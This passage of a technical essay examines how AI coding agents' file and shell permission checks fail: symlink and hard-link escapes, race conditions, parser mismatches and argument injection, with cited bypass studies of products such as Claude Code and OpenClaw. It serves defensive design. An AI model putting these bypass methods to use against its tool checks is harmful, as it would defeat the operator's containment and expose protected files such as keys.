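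However, a validator that always refused in this case would never let the agent create a file. The error "nothing exists at this path" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the name is free, or that the name belongs to a link whose target doesn't exist. Suppose the project contains a link named `report.txt` that points to `/srv/agent/keys/new.pem`, and there is no such file yet. Canonicalizing `report.txt` fails just as it would for a new file. If the validator then approves the path because its parent directory is the project, the write goes through the link and creates a file among the keys. So even a validator that admits only this one error to its new-file branch has to look at the directory entry itself, without following it:

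```text
locate_for_writing(path):
    if an entry exists at path, not counting what it may link to:
        if the entry is a link, refuse
        return canonicalize(path)
    name = the last component of path
    if name is empty, "." or "..", refuse
    return canonicalize(the directory part of path) + "/" + name
Any error refuses the call.
```

The validator then compares the result by component, as before. If `write_file` can create missing directories, the validator has to canonicalize the nearest parent directory that exists, then append the remaining components, each of which must be a plain name. Someone could still put a link in place between the check and the write, which is a separate problem.

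According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's editing tools refuse to write to a path that is itself a link and direct the model to the link's target. Many links are harmless, but a legitimate write takes only one extra call, in which the model requests the target by its own path and the program checks that request like any other. The tools also refuse when they can't determine where a path leads, for example because two links point at each other.

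### Names that only the file system can compare

Even canonical paths can be hard to compare, because file systems have different rules for when two names match. macOS and Windows by default treat `Project` and `project` as the same name, whereas Linux normally treats them as different. On a Mac, if the allowed directory is listed as `/srv/agent/project`, a validator that compares the exact text may refuse `/srv/agent/Project/config/test.yaml` even though it is inside that directory. This mistake is only a nuisance in an allowlist, but it makes a denylist insecure, because a rule against `keys` would miss `Keys`.

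Converting paths to lowercase before comparing them can allow access to the wrong directory on Linux, where `/srv/agent/Project` and `/srv/agent/project` may be different directories and the operator may have listed only one. Checking which operating system the machine runs isn't enough either, because both Windows and Linux can change case sensitivity for a single directory.

Accented letters cause similar trouble. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. Apple's current file system treats both forms as the same name, but most Linux file systems store the bytes as given and treat them as two different names. A validator that converts names to one form before comparing them will therefore treat two different directories on Linux as the same directory.

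A more reliable method compares directory identifiers instead of names. On Unix-like systems, each directory has a number that identifies it within its volume, and Windows has an equivalent. The validator can start from the directory that holds the resolved file and move up one parent at a time, checking whether any directory along the way has the same volume and number as the allowed one. It needs no rules about capital letters or accents, because the file system has already applied its own. Some network file systems assign these numbers less reliably, so the method suits local disks best.

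Windows has more ways to write the same path. It accepts both forward slashes and backslashes, in most programs ignores dots and spaces at the end of a name, and may give a long name a short alias. Junctions also redirect one directory to another, much like symbolic links. Claude Code converts Windows paths to the Unix form before comparing them with its rules, so `C:\Users\alice` becomes `/c/Users/alice`. It also resolves both junctions and symbolic links.

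A Windows network path such as `\\server\share\file` refers to a file on another computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, looking up such a path can contact that computer, and Windows may send it the user's credentials. A validator that canonicalizes a path before deciding whether to allow it can therefore expose the credentials even if it then rejects the path. To prevent this, the validator has to recognize network paths from their text and refuse them, or ask for approval, before it resolves anything. A link inside the project can also point to a network path, so the validator should check a link's target before following it.

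Since version 2.1.292, Claude Code has asked for separate approval before its file tools read from a network path. An allow rule doesn't remove this approval step, even if it covers the whole tool. In the mode that never asks for approval, Claude Code refuses the read. An operator who needs files from a shared drive can give the drive a local path and make that path a working directory.

### Hard links

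Canonicalization can't detect a hard link, which is a second directory entry for the same file, because neither entry refers to the other. If someone creates `/srv/agent/project/sample.pem` as a hard link to the production key, that path is already canonical. Every version of the check permits it, and `read_file` returns the key.

Part of the problem is that the definition of containment assumes a file has one location. A file can have hard links in two directories, so the path that the operating system reached really is inside the project. But the operator cares about the contents of the key, which are stored under a path outside the project as well.

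The file system records how many names a file has, so a validator could refuse any file with more than one. But it can't find the other names without searching the whole volume, and extra names are often harmless. The JavaScript package manager pnpm, for example, commonly uses hard links to share one copy of a library among many projects. Refusing to read those files would break ordinary work, but blocking writes is easier to justify because an edit in one project would change the library in every project that shares it.

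Other limits make hard links less dangerous than symbolic ones. They can't cross from one volume to another, and ordinary users generally can't make them for directories. Git doesn't store them, so a downloaded repository can't contain one, though it can contain a symbolic link. Many Linux systems also let users create hard links only to files that they own or can both read and write. An attacker would usually need another way to run commands on the machine first. An operator can keep the project on its own volume, or run the agent under an account that has no permission to read the key. The second measure is better because it works for every kind of link.

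### Matching both the requested and the resolved path

When the model requests a path, Claude Code checks its rules against both that path and the one it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if it covers both paths, while a deny rule applies if it covers either one.

Suppose the operator allows reads in the project and denies reads in `/srv/agent/keys`. The model requests `/srv/agent/project/shared/deploy.pem`, which resolves to a path in `/srv/agent/keys`. The allow rule doesn't apply because it matches the requested path but not the resolved one. Claude Code blocks the read because the resolved path matches the deny rule. Without the deny rule, the allow rule still wouldn't have approved the call.

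The rule also doesn't approve some harmless paths. `/srv/agent/current/config/test.yaml` leads to a file inside the project, so the check in the last column of the table permits it, but Claude Code's allow rule for the project doesn't cover it because the requested path is outside the project. When canonicalization works, the resolved path alone determines containment, so also checking the requested path adds little. The extra check ensures that a mistake in resolving the path can't by itself approve a file that the operator never named. The drawback is usually an unnecessary question to the user.

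A deny rule should clearly apply if either path matches. An operator who denies `/srv/agent/project/deploy` wants to block that directory under any name the agent uses to reach it, and would expect the rule to keep working if somebody replaced the directory with a link.

The entries in the list also need to be resolved. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, and before version 2.1.268, a Claude Code deny rule for `/etc` did not apply when the model used the longer path. An entry can also refer to the wrong directory. In Claude Code's rules, a pattern with a single leading slash starts from a directory associated with the settings file, and only a double slash starts from the root of the file system. An operator who copies `/srv/agent/keys/**` into a deny rule therefore blocks a directory that probably doesn't exist, and the rule does not protect the keys. The same mistake in an allow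 rule would soon show up as unexpected permission prompts.

If a tool call requires the user's approval, the prompt should show the resolved path. *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz, reports flaws in how six widely used coding assistants handle links. Some wrote to the linked file before the user could approve anything. Others asked first but named only the link, so the user appeared to be approving an edit to a project settings file when the target was a sensitive file elsewhere. In several cases, the model had correctly identified the target in its reasoning.

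Three of the six vendors had fixed the problem by the time Wiz published. Anthropic, whose Claude Code was among the six products, rejected the report as outside its threat model because the user had agreed to trust the directory and then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that a link warning had shipped before the report arrived, although Wiz lists a later version among those it tested. Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive when a user knowingly works in a hostile directory. It is less persuasive about the approval of the edit, because users can't meaningfully consent to a write if the program hasn't shown them its destination. Wiz recommends resolving links before the prompt appears, warning when the target is outside the workspace, and writing nothing until the user has answered.

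### How common the fault is in MCP servers

Security researchers call this kind of fault path traversal, and several surveys have looked for it in MCP servers. Their figures range from 82% to less than 1%, mostly because they count different things.

The highest figure comes from the security company Endor Labs. Kennedy reports that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal". A server that uses these operations would be counted even if it had a perfect containment check, so the figure measures how many servers need such a check, not how many lack one.

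In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran automated code analyzers on 222 Python repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. The analyzers flagged path traversal in 82 of them, or 37%. These flags are unconfirmed matches to suspicious patterns. An analyzer can often detect that an argument reaches a file operation, but is less reliable at determining whether the code in between makes it safe.

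Other work gives an idea of how many such matches are real flaws. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness, then labeled a sample of the findings by hand. The eight did not include path traversal, but for the two kinds that most depended on what the program later did with a value, only 17% and 24% of the labeled findings were real. If the same held for the 82 repositories, between 14 and 20 would have a real flaw, or 6% to 9% of all the repositories sampled. This is only a rough guide, because Kraishan's scanner matched text patterns, while the analyzers that Kumar and colleagues used can follow a value through the code.

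In *Hunt Them All*, the survey with the most manual checking, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro had a language model search about 19,000 repositories. The model produced 17,558 reports of vulnerabilities of all kinds, which a second pass reduced to just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random, had another model discard the weak ones, and reviewed the remaining 438 themselves. They confirmed 93, of which about 18 (19%) were path traversal.

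They estimate that the whole collection contains about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities, but they calculate this by multiplying a per-report rate by a count of repositories. Multiplying the rate by the 15,000 reports instead gives about 610, of which roughly 116 would be path traversal. Those 116 would affect at most 0.6% of the repositories, not counting flaws that the models missed or wrongly discarded.

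For agents, this figure is probably too low. The researchers set aside more than half of the 438 reports as irrelevant in context. Some of these were about servers that run on the user's own machine, where anyone able to contact the server directly already has more serious access. That reasoning holds for an ordinary intruder but not for prompt injection, where, as Kennedy points out, the model itself passes the harmful argument to the server. Oliveira and Fiser acknowledge that some of the reports they set aside may be exploitable.

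Tests of running servers give a third kind of evidence. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that a July 2026 active test of 414 servers on the public internet found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including path traversal. Even if most of the 68 were path traversal, they would affect fewer than 17% of the servers. Servers on the public internet may also be less likely to offer file tools than those people run on their own machines.

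The estimates from Kumar and colleagues' sample and from Oliveira and Fiser's are shares of all servers, including those that never open a file on request. An operator choosing a file server needs the share of servers accepting paths that fail to keep those paths inside the allowed directory, which is higher by an unknown amount.

Public disclosures can't give us the rate either, but they show that the fault is a common one. He et al. searched the CVE database for MCP vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. Of the 24 they could validate, five were path traversal, second only to command injection with seven. The faults in Anthropic's Git server matter beyond that server because, as Kennedy notes, it is a reference implementation whose code other developers are meant to copy.

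## Changes between the check and the file operation

A correct containment check can still let the wrong file through. The validator resolves the path before the tool opens the file, and where the path leads can change in between. Opening the canonical path that the validator approved doesn't prevent this, because that path is still text, which the operating system resolves again when the tool opens the file.

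Suppose the project has an ordinary directory named `out`, with a dummy key for tests in `out/deploy.pem`. The model asks to read that file while a second process is running on the machine. Time runs down the table:

| Validator and file tool | Second process |
| --- | --- |
| Canonicalizes `/srv/agent/project/out/deploy.pem`. The path contains no links, so it stays the same. | |
| Finds that the path is inside the project and approves it. | |
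| | Replaces the directory `out` with a link to `/srv/agent/keys`. |
| Opens the approved path. The operating system follows the link and returns the production key. | |

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, defines it as checking the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change in between and invalidate the check. According to the entry, not every problem with links is of this kind. The link faults in the Filesystem server and Cursor, for example, needed no careful timing, because the link could already exist when the check ran.

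### Names and handles

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace the fault to the two ways a Unix program can refer to a file. One is a path, which the operating system looks up component by component each time the program uses it. The other is a file descriptor, a number the program receives when it opens a file. The descriptor stays attached to that file even if someone renames the file or puts another in its place. Another process can therefore change which file a path refers to between the check and the use, but it can't redirect a program that does both through one descriptor.

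They set out two conditions for an exploitable fault. The program must have a gap between two operations where the second relies on the first, and someone untrusted must be able to change what the name refers to during that gap. To test the second condition, they check whether an untrusted user could alter any directory along the path. A coding agent will often meet this condition, because the operator allowed the project directory so that the agent and the programs it runs could write there.

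Bishop and Dilger also wrote a tool that searched source code for such gaps, and ran it on the mail program sendmail. It reported 24, and their manual check found that five were real. One of the five let an ordinary user loosen the permissions on other people's private files. The next release of sendmail fixed this by changing permissions through a file descriptor instead of a path, on systems that supported doing so.

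### Wrappers around system calls

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file. A system call wrapper intercepts the request, checks its arguments against a policy, and allows or refuses it, much as a validator does with tool calls. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that programs could bypass several of these wrappers.

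When a program asks to open a file, it gives the kernel the memory address of the path. The wrapper copies the path from that address and checks it, and the kernel then makes its own copy and uses that. If another part of the program overwrites the path between the two copies, the kernel opens a different path from the one the wrapper approved. Watson exploited faults of this type in three wrapper systems, with a 100% success rate. In one of them, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, 16 of the 23 wrappers he considered had at least one vulnerability.

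Watson distinguishes changing an argument's text from changing what the text refers to. An agent runtime can prevent the first fairly easily, because a tool call arrives as a single message that the runtime can parse once before giving the same values to the validator and the tool. The problem returns if a component rewrites the arguments after validation. Parsing once does not prevent the directory swap in the table, which changes what the path refers to but not its text.

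He preferred to put security checks inside the kernel, where they can hold a lock on an object until the operation is finished. In a blog post from the workshop, Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), he called wrappers a bad idea for anyone unwilling to redesign the operating system around messages. A file tool can apply this advice by using the existing kernel to enforce containment while opening the file.

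### How often the attacker wins

The gap is usually very short, which made these attacks seem unlikely to succeed. In *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, Wei and Pu cite a success rate of a few percent against the text editor vi for files under one megabyte. They argue that multiprocessor machines make such attacks practical because success depends less on when each program is scheduled to run. The gaps Watson reported in the Wrappers Toolkit were often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or less than five microseconds on his machine.

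*Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) reports measurements of a flaw in runc, a program that sets up containers (isolated environments that share the host's kernel). The flaw, disclosed in 2021, let an attacker expose the host's files inside a container by swapping a directory after runc had checked it. The median gap between the check and the file operation was at most 28 microseconds, yet the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 unaided runs (about 30%).

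A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe. Naeem and Henry found that two testing methods that looked only at the outcome labeled the vulnerable version of runc "fixed" in 800 trials because the swap came too late. Their tool, Chronos, pauses the program just before the file operation, makes the swap, and lets the program continue. With that pause, all 100 attacks on the vulnerable version succeeded. Chronos also helped them find incomplete fixes in chrony and rpm, where the repaired code still looked up some paths by name. The developer of a file tool can build a similar pause into its tests.

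### Who could make the change

An attacker who controls the model's output still needs something to change the file system at the right moment. This could be a background process that the agent started earlier, such as a development server or the install script of a downloaded package. It could also be a parallel tool call, since one call can unpack an archive that contains a link while another is between its check and its file operation. Another user with write access to the project could also make the change, for instance on a shared build server. Neil (2025) notes in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* that machines with several users are now uncommon, but that archives and containers still give attackers access to parts of a file system.

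The attack is useful only if the second process has less access than the file tool. In the running example, a background process under the agent's own account could read the production key directly. But if the operator confines shell commands to the project and leaves the file tools unconfined, a confined process can't read the key itself. It can still create a link to the key for `read_file` to follow. The runc flaw was similar, since the attacker was inside a container and runc was not.

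Waiting for human approval can lengthen the gap from microseconds to minutes or hours, and the path may change in that time. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, another toolkit for building agents, execute approved calls without rereading the approval or the external state. It proposes that authorization must hold when the effect takes place. When one service grants approval and another holds the resource, the first would issue an expiring, single-use reservation for that exact effect, and the second would consume the reservation as part of the write.

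### Confirming the location at opening

The easiest response is to check the path again just before opening it. This shortens the gap, which MITRE says makes an attack harder but "will not fix the problem". Checking after the operation is no better if the damage is already done. Naeem and Henry label a program vulnerable if it acts on the wrong object, even if it then detects the swap and aborts.

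A tool can open a file, query the operating system to identify it, and compare it with the approved file before reading anything. The open handle can't switch to another file, so changing what the path points to after the comparison doesn't affect the read. For a write, the tool must first open the file without creating or emptying it, because either change would happen before the comparison.

According to Anthropic's documentation, when a Claude Code tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still resolves to the location that the permission check approved. This should catch a link that someone swapped in while the user was reading the prompt. It can also catch a swap that redirects the tool to a different file inside the project, which a containment check would permit. A swap in the last few microseconds might still succeed, depending on whether Claude Code examines the file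 it has opened or looks up the path again. The documentation doesn't specify which it does.

### Opening files through a directory handle

A stronger repair avoids resolving the full path a second time. Unix systems have a call named `openat`, which opens a name relative to a directory handle. The tool opens the allowed directory once, before the model makes any calls, and then goes down one component at a time:

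```text
open_inside(allowed_directory_handle, relative_path):
    if relative_path is empty or absolute, or contains "..", refuse
    handle = allowed_directory_handle
    for each component of relative_path except the last:
        handle = open that directory relative to handle,
                 without following links
    return open the last component relative to handle,
           without following links
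Any error refuses the call.
```

If the second process replaces `out` before the tool reaches it, the tool finds a link and refuses. If it replaces `out` later, the tool already has a handle to the original directory and opens the dummy key, not the production key.

The restrictions in the code are necessary because `openat` alone doesn't keep file access inside the directory. According to the proposal for a safer interface in the Go programming language, `openat` accepts absolute paths, relative paths that leave the directory, and links that lead outside. The code refuses `..` because another process could move a directory while the tool is inside it, and `..` would then lead to a different parent. Refusing every link is cruder because it also blocks harmless ones.

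Linux can do the whole walk in one call, `openat2`, available since kernel 5.6. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* says that the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any component of the path leads outside the given directory. A relative link that stays inside still works. Absolute paths and absolute links fail even if they lead back into the project, so the tool has to convert an absolute argument to a relative one first. A mistake in that conversion might make the tool open the wrong file in the project, but not one outside it.

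When the kernel can't rule out that a simultaneous change let a `..` step escape the allowed directory, it returns an error, and the tool may try again. After a few attempts, the tool should refuse the call. Falling back to an ordinary open brings back the original fault, whether the tool does so after these errors or because the kernel is too old to support `openat2`.

The usual C library on Linux provides no function for this call, so programmers must invoke it by number. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent option, which replaced an earlier one that a bug had made effectively insecure. Other file operations may have no such protection. Naeem and Henry point out that `mount`, the call behind the runc flaw, takes paths but offers none of these options.

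### Go's os.Root and Docker Agent

Go has offered a more portable version since release 1.24. A program opens a directory as an `os.Root` and uses its methods to read, create or delete files by relative name. Neil explains that on Unix the implementation uses `openat` and related calls. It follows links that stay inside the directory and refuses those that leave it. On Windows, the implementation also prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the directory while in use. Opening paths with many components can be much slower this way.

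The protection varies by platform and by method. According to comments in the Go source code (2024), `os.Root` remains vulnerable to the race in programs built to run inside a JavaScript environment, such as Node.js, and can't guarantee containment there. On Unix, the methods that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps may act on a link instead of its target if someone replaces the file with a link during the operation. The method that creates links doesn't check where they point, so a tool built on it could leave a link to `/srv/agent/keys` in the project. `os.Root` wouldn't follow that link, but a backup script might.

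Docker's *Filesystem Tool* describes Docker Agent's file tools as unrestricted by default. If the operator supplies a list of allowed directories, the program resolves links and checks that the path is inside an allowed directory, then performs the operation through an `os.Root` for that directory. Because of `os.Root`, the operation fails if a link leading outside that directory appears after the check.

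`os.Root` protects the outer boundary of each allowed directory, but not necessarily a denied path inside it. Suppose the operator allows the project and denies `/srv/agent/project/private`. If a second process replaces `out` with a relative link to `private` after the check, the path stays inside the project, so `os.Root` allows it. Only the earlier check then enforces the denial. Docker Agent can also run a command, such as a code formatter, after each edit. It gives the command the file's absolute path, which the command looks up without the protection of `os.Root`.

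### Mounts, hard links and changed contents

A mount makes a disk or directory appear at some point in the file system. If an administrator mounts `/srv/agent/keys` inside the project, both `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `os.Root` treat the keys as part of the project. Neil defends this choice for `os.Root`, arguing that ordinary users can create links but not this kind of mount. That seems reasonable for most agents, but if an operator mounts a host directory into an agent's workspace, everything in it becomes reachable. On Linux, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` refuses to cross any mount, but the manual warns that using it indiscriminately can break working systems.

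None of these repairs stops hard links, which also pass the containment check. `os.Root` also permits device files and the special files in `/proc`, where Linux exposes information about running processes. Some `/proc` entries act like links but lead directly to an object, possibly outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks these links, but that may change, so the manual recommends also setting `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS`.

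A handle keeps the tool on the same file, but the file's contents can still change. After a validator scans and approves a script, another process can edit it before the agent runs it.

### Stale information in language model agents

A language model agent has another, much longer gap between reading something and acting on it, because the model takes time to decide what to do. There is still little research on this gap. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers in this category.

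In the earlier paper, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They labeled 56 by hand as tasks in which one call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. These labels identify opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks.

They then tried three defenses with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced the number of such plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third defense fused two tool calls into one so the model no longer ran between them, which cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

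With all three combined, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% baseline is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the plans the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight plans, or 12% of all 66. The shorter gap should help against accidental changes, but at 0.07 seconds it is still 2,500 times as long as the gap in runc, which would give an attacker on the same machine plenty of time to exploit it.

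In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. After an agent had looked at a page, an advertisement covered a button, a price rose, or a login code expired. All ten agents failed on at least one of these three types of change.

Agents that clicked at screen coordinates could hit the wrong target if the layout moved. Agents that selected a specific page element often avoided this mistake, and if the element had disappeared, the action usually failed. Coordinates are like a file path in this respect, and a reference to an element is like a file handle. Selecting the element did not help when the button stayed the same but the price beside it changed.

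Jiang and colleagues' defense monitors the page while the model plans and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. This shortens the gap between the check and the action from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds. They acknowledge that it can't remove the gap entirely, because browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it checks and clicks.

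## Arguments that another program interprets

A validator can look up a path in the file system to see where it leads. The `command` argument of `run_shell` is harder to check because it is closer to a small program. A shell rewrites the text and starts other programs, each of which interprets the words it receives. The first premise of the argument for allowlists is that the check and the tool agree on what each value refers to. For `run_shell`, that premise must hold for the shell and every program it starts.

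Suppose the operator decides that the maintenance agent needs a shell after all, but only to inspect files. They add `run_shell` to the policy with five permitted commands: `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `sort` and `uniq`. The validator refuses the call unless the first word of the command is on this list.

### What a shell does to a command

A shell such as Bash processes a command in roughly these steps:

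1. It splits the text into separate commands at `;`, `|`, `&&`, line breaks and similar separators.
2. It replaces parts of the text. `$NAME` becomes the value of a variable, `*.txt` becomes the names of matching files, and `$(...)` becomes the output of the command inside the parentheses, which the shell runs first.
3. It opens the files named in any redirections, so `> out.txt` sends the output to that file.
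4. It starts the program named by the first word and passes it the other words as a list.

The operator's validator checks only the first word of the command text, so it allows `sort notes.txt > config/test.yaml`, which overwrites the test configuration. Anything after a semicolon also runs unchecked.

MITRE's *CWE-78* defines command injection as building an operating system command from outside input without neutralizing the characters that could change it. In the usual case, a program inserts a value, such as a host name, into a fixed command. If the value contains a separator, the shell runs a second command the developer never intended. The entry also covers programs that accept a whole command from outside, which `run_shell` does by design.

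Argument injection happens when a program interprets a data value as an option. In MITRE's *CWE-88*, an example script passes a file name to `ls` after checking that the name contains only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. The check prevents command injection by blocking separators, but it accepts names that begin with a hyphen. `ls` treats such a name as options, which could make it list every subdirectory as well.

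Command injection uses a shell, or something like one, to start a program the developer didn't choose, whereas argument injection changes what the chosen program does and doesn't need a shell. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case in the Claude Agent SDK for Python, a library for building agents. When resuming a session, the library passed the session ID to another program without checking it. That program treated an ID beginning with a hyphen as an option, which an attacker could use to run commands. The fault affected only applications that accepted session IDs from outsiders, and version 0.2.121 fixed it.

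### When the checker and the shell disagree

The obvious improvement is to parse the whole command and check each part, but this works only if the validator's parser follows the same many rules as the shell.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines three flaws in the command allowlist of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The developers patched them separately in February 2026, but the analysis traces all three to the assumption that parsing a command's text shows what the command will do. In one, the checker and the shell had different rules for a backslash before a line break, so the checker missed a nested command. A checker can avoid this kind of fault by applying the shell's rule or by refusing commands that contain line breaks.

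Other products have had similar faults. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30303*, the coding agent Axon Code used a Unix parsing library to check commands for the Windows command interpreter, which has a different escape character. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reports that Claude Code's read-only check mishandled short options and the variable that controls how a shell splits text into words, a flaw Anthropic has fixed. Roo Code altered the command before comparing it with the list, so it checked different text from what ran. Its developers ended the project in May 2026, and Cornelißen advises users to switch to a maintained tool.

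In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands, 113 of them in OpenClaw and 58 in ten mainstream agents. Li also tested eight coding agents by giving each command to the agent's own checker and, separately, to Bash in an isolated container, then recording which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker approved a command whose effects broke the policy.

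Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both relied on a parsing library that sometimes missed the boundary between two commands, so their checkers approved one harmless command while Bash ran two. Li reported the fault in November 2026 and withheld the exact input until the developers could fix it. Qwen Code correctly detected nested commands, but a user's allow rule for the outer command overrode the result.

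### Why a list of safe commands is not enough

Even if the operator's validator parsed every command exactly as the shell does, it would still approve `uniq notes.txt config/test.yaml`. The `uniq` program removes repeated lines, and if it receives two file names, it writes the result to the second. This command therefore overwrites the configuration file.

Many inspection programs have features like this. Some have an option that names an output file, and others have one that names a helper program to run. A few take similar settings from environment variables, which a command can set before the program's name. An allowlist of command names leaves all of these features available.

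Li collected 55 commands that use only common inspection programs but write a file or start another program. Of the eight checkers, Continue permitted nine of these commands, Mistral Vibe permitted 20, and the other six permitted between 39 and 47. In 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* reported that argument injection through pre-approved commands let attackers run their own code in three popular agent products without human approval.

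Li also had two models operate the actual products. Commands that broke the configured rules took effect in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In six of the nine DeepSeek trials where no such command took effect, the model issued no command, so the checker had nothing to stop. Li's prompts directly requested the commands, so these trials show that the gaps exist in the finished products but don't measure how often a hidden injection would succeed.

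Listing the permitted options is more reliable than blocking the dangerous ones, because a denylist permits any dangerous option it omits. Mistral Vibe has hand-written checks for 15 programs and still permitted 20 of the 55 commands. Trail of Bits argues that selective filtering requires knowing every option of every permitted program, and common utilities have hundreds between them.

### Running a fixed program without a shell

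An operating system can start a program directly from a list of words without a shell processing the text, so separators, dollar signs and asterisks have no special meaning. MITRE rates this fix as highly effective, and most programming languages support it.

Running a command without a shell doesn't help if the program that starts is itself a shell or a language interpreter. MITRE describes a backup tool that launched a Windows script through the command interpreter, which made command separators dangerous again. Avoiding the shell also doesn't stop an attacker from injecting command-line options. Most of the systems that Trail of Bits describes already ran their permitted commands without a shell, and argument injection still worked. By contrast, all eight products in Li's study passed the text to a shell.

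The next step is to fix the program and its options in the tool's code, so the model supplies only the data. Instead of `run_shell`, the operator could offer a tool that searches a file for some text:

```text
search_text(text, path):
    file = the canonical path that the containment check approved
    run ["grep", "-n", "-F", "--", text, file] without a shell
```

The model can't choose a different program or add a redirection. The `-F` option makes `grep` search for the literal text instead of interpreting it as a regular expression, which is another small language.

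The `--` marks the end of the options, so `grep` treats everything after it as data. Without it, `grep` could parse search text that begins with a hyphen as an option. The approved path needs less protection because a canonical path on Linux begins with a slash, so `grep` won't parse it as an option.

The separator has limits too. It doesn't limit how many file names follow, so `uniq` would still write to the second one. It doesn't protect values that come before it, and not every program uses it the same way. Git uses it to separate version names from file paths, so a tool can't put a version name after it. In such cases, the tool can require the value to begin with a letter or digit, another fix that MITRE suggests for its `ls` example.

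### Purpose-built tools

A tool may not need to start another program. MITRE recommends using library functions where possible, and most languages have them for searching, sorting and listing files. A `search_text` tool written this way has no command line, so neither kind of injection can occur, but it still needs to check that the path is inside an allowed directory.

The drawback is that somebody has to write a tool for each job. An agent with six narrow tools can't combine programs in unplanned ways as it could with a shell, which is often useful for maintenance work. It may also need several calls to do what one command could.

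A tool with narrow parameters can also have broad effects. An agent can't inject arguments into a `run_tests` tool that has no parameters, but the tool runs the project's test files, which the agent can change with `write_file`. Approving the tool in effect approves any code that the agent puts in a test. Trail of Bits rates tools with their own input checks as much safer than a list of safe commands, but less safe than a sandbox.

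### Refusing what the checker cannot parse

If the agent needs to write shell commands, the validator can limit them to a small part of the shell language. Joshi recommends a strict parser for allow rules, because misinterpreting a command could run something the operator never permitted, and a permissive parser for deny rules, so that they cover anything that might be dangerous even when the parser is unsure. Whenever the strict parser fails, Joshi recommends asking the user. Joshi's own program doesn't yet meet this standard.

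Li's design, ShellPlan, goes further by removing the shell's separate interpretation. It parses the command once into a plan that lists the programs, their arguments and any redirections. For each program it knows, it checks the options against a permitted list and limits the number of file names; for example, `uniq` may have only one. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the programs directly from it. An earlier version without the lists of permitted options approved 32 of the 55 commands that misused inspection programs.

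ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 attack commands in Li's tests. It declined to approve 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands, compared with 28 for Mistral Vibe and 37 for Codex. Li then gave ten models a set of tasks with nobody available to approve commands. Without a check, 62 of 90 attacks succeeded, and with ShellPlan none did. However, the models completed fewer legitimate tasks with ShellPlan, 74 out of 100 instead of 93. The six frontier models completed four fewer of their 60 tasks, while the four smaller models completed 18 of their 40, down from 33. The frontier models were presumably better at rewriting a refused command in a form that ShellPlan accepts.

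In recordings of real agents, ShellPlan approved 343 of 456 read-only steps from one set of software repair tasks. It approved none of the 108 in a set from the OpenHands agent, because every command began by changing the working directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li suggests adding support for this, which would presumably let it approve many of those steps.

The guarantee also doesn't cover reading confidential files through a permitted command, since Li's threat model includes only unwanted writes and programs. In the running example, a permitted `cat` could still print the production key. To prevent this, the operator would have to run the containment check on each file name in the plan. The plan makes this practical because it shows which words are file names for recognized programs.

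The guarantee also doesn't cover test runners. When Li used a policy that permitted a test runner, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan approved had prohibited effects, all from running tests.

### How Claude Code matches commands

Claude Code accepts ordinary shell commands and tries to match their text against rules. Suppose the only allow rule is `npm test *`, which permits the project's test command with any further words. In Manual mode, Anthropic's documentation implies these results:

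| Command | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `npm test` | runs | The rule covers it. |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | runs | Claude Code removes the wrapper `timeout` before matching. |
| `ls && npm test` | runs | `ls` is on a built-in list of read-only commands, and the rule covers the rest. |
| `npm test && npm publish` | asks | No rule covers `npm publish`. |
| `npm test &&` | asks | The command is incomplete, so Claude Code treats it as unparseable. |
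| `docker exec web npm test` | asks | `docker exec` is not a wrapper that Claude Code removes. |

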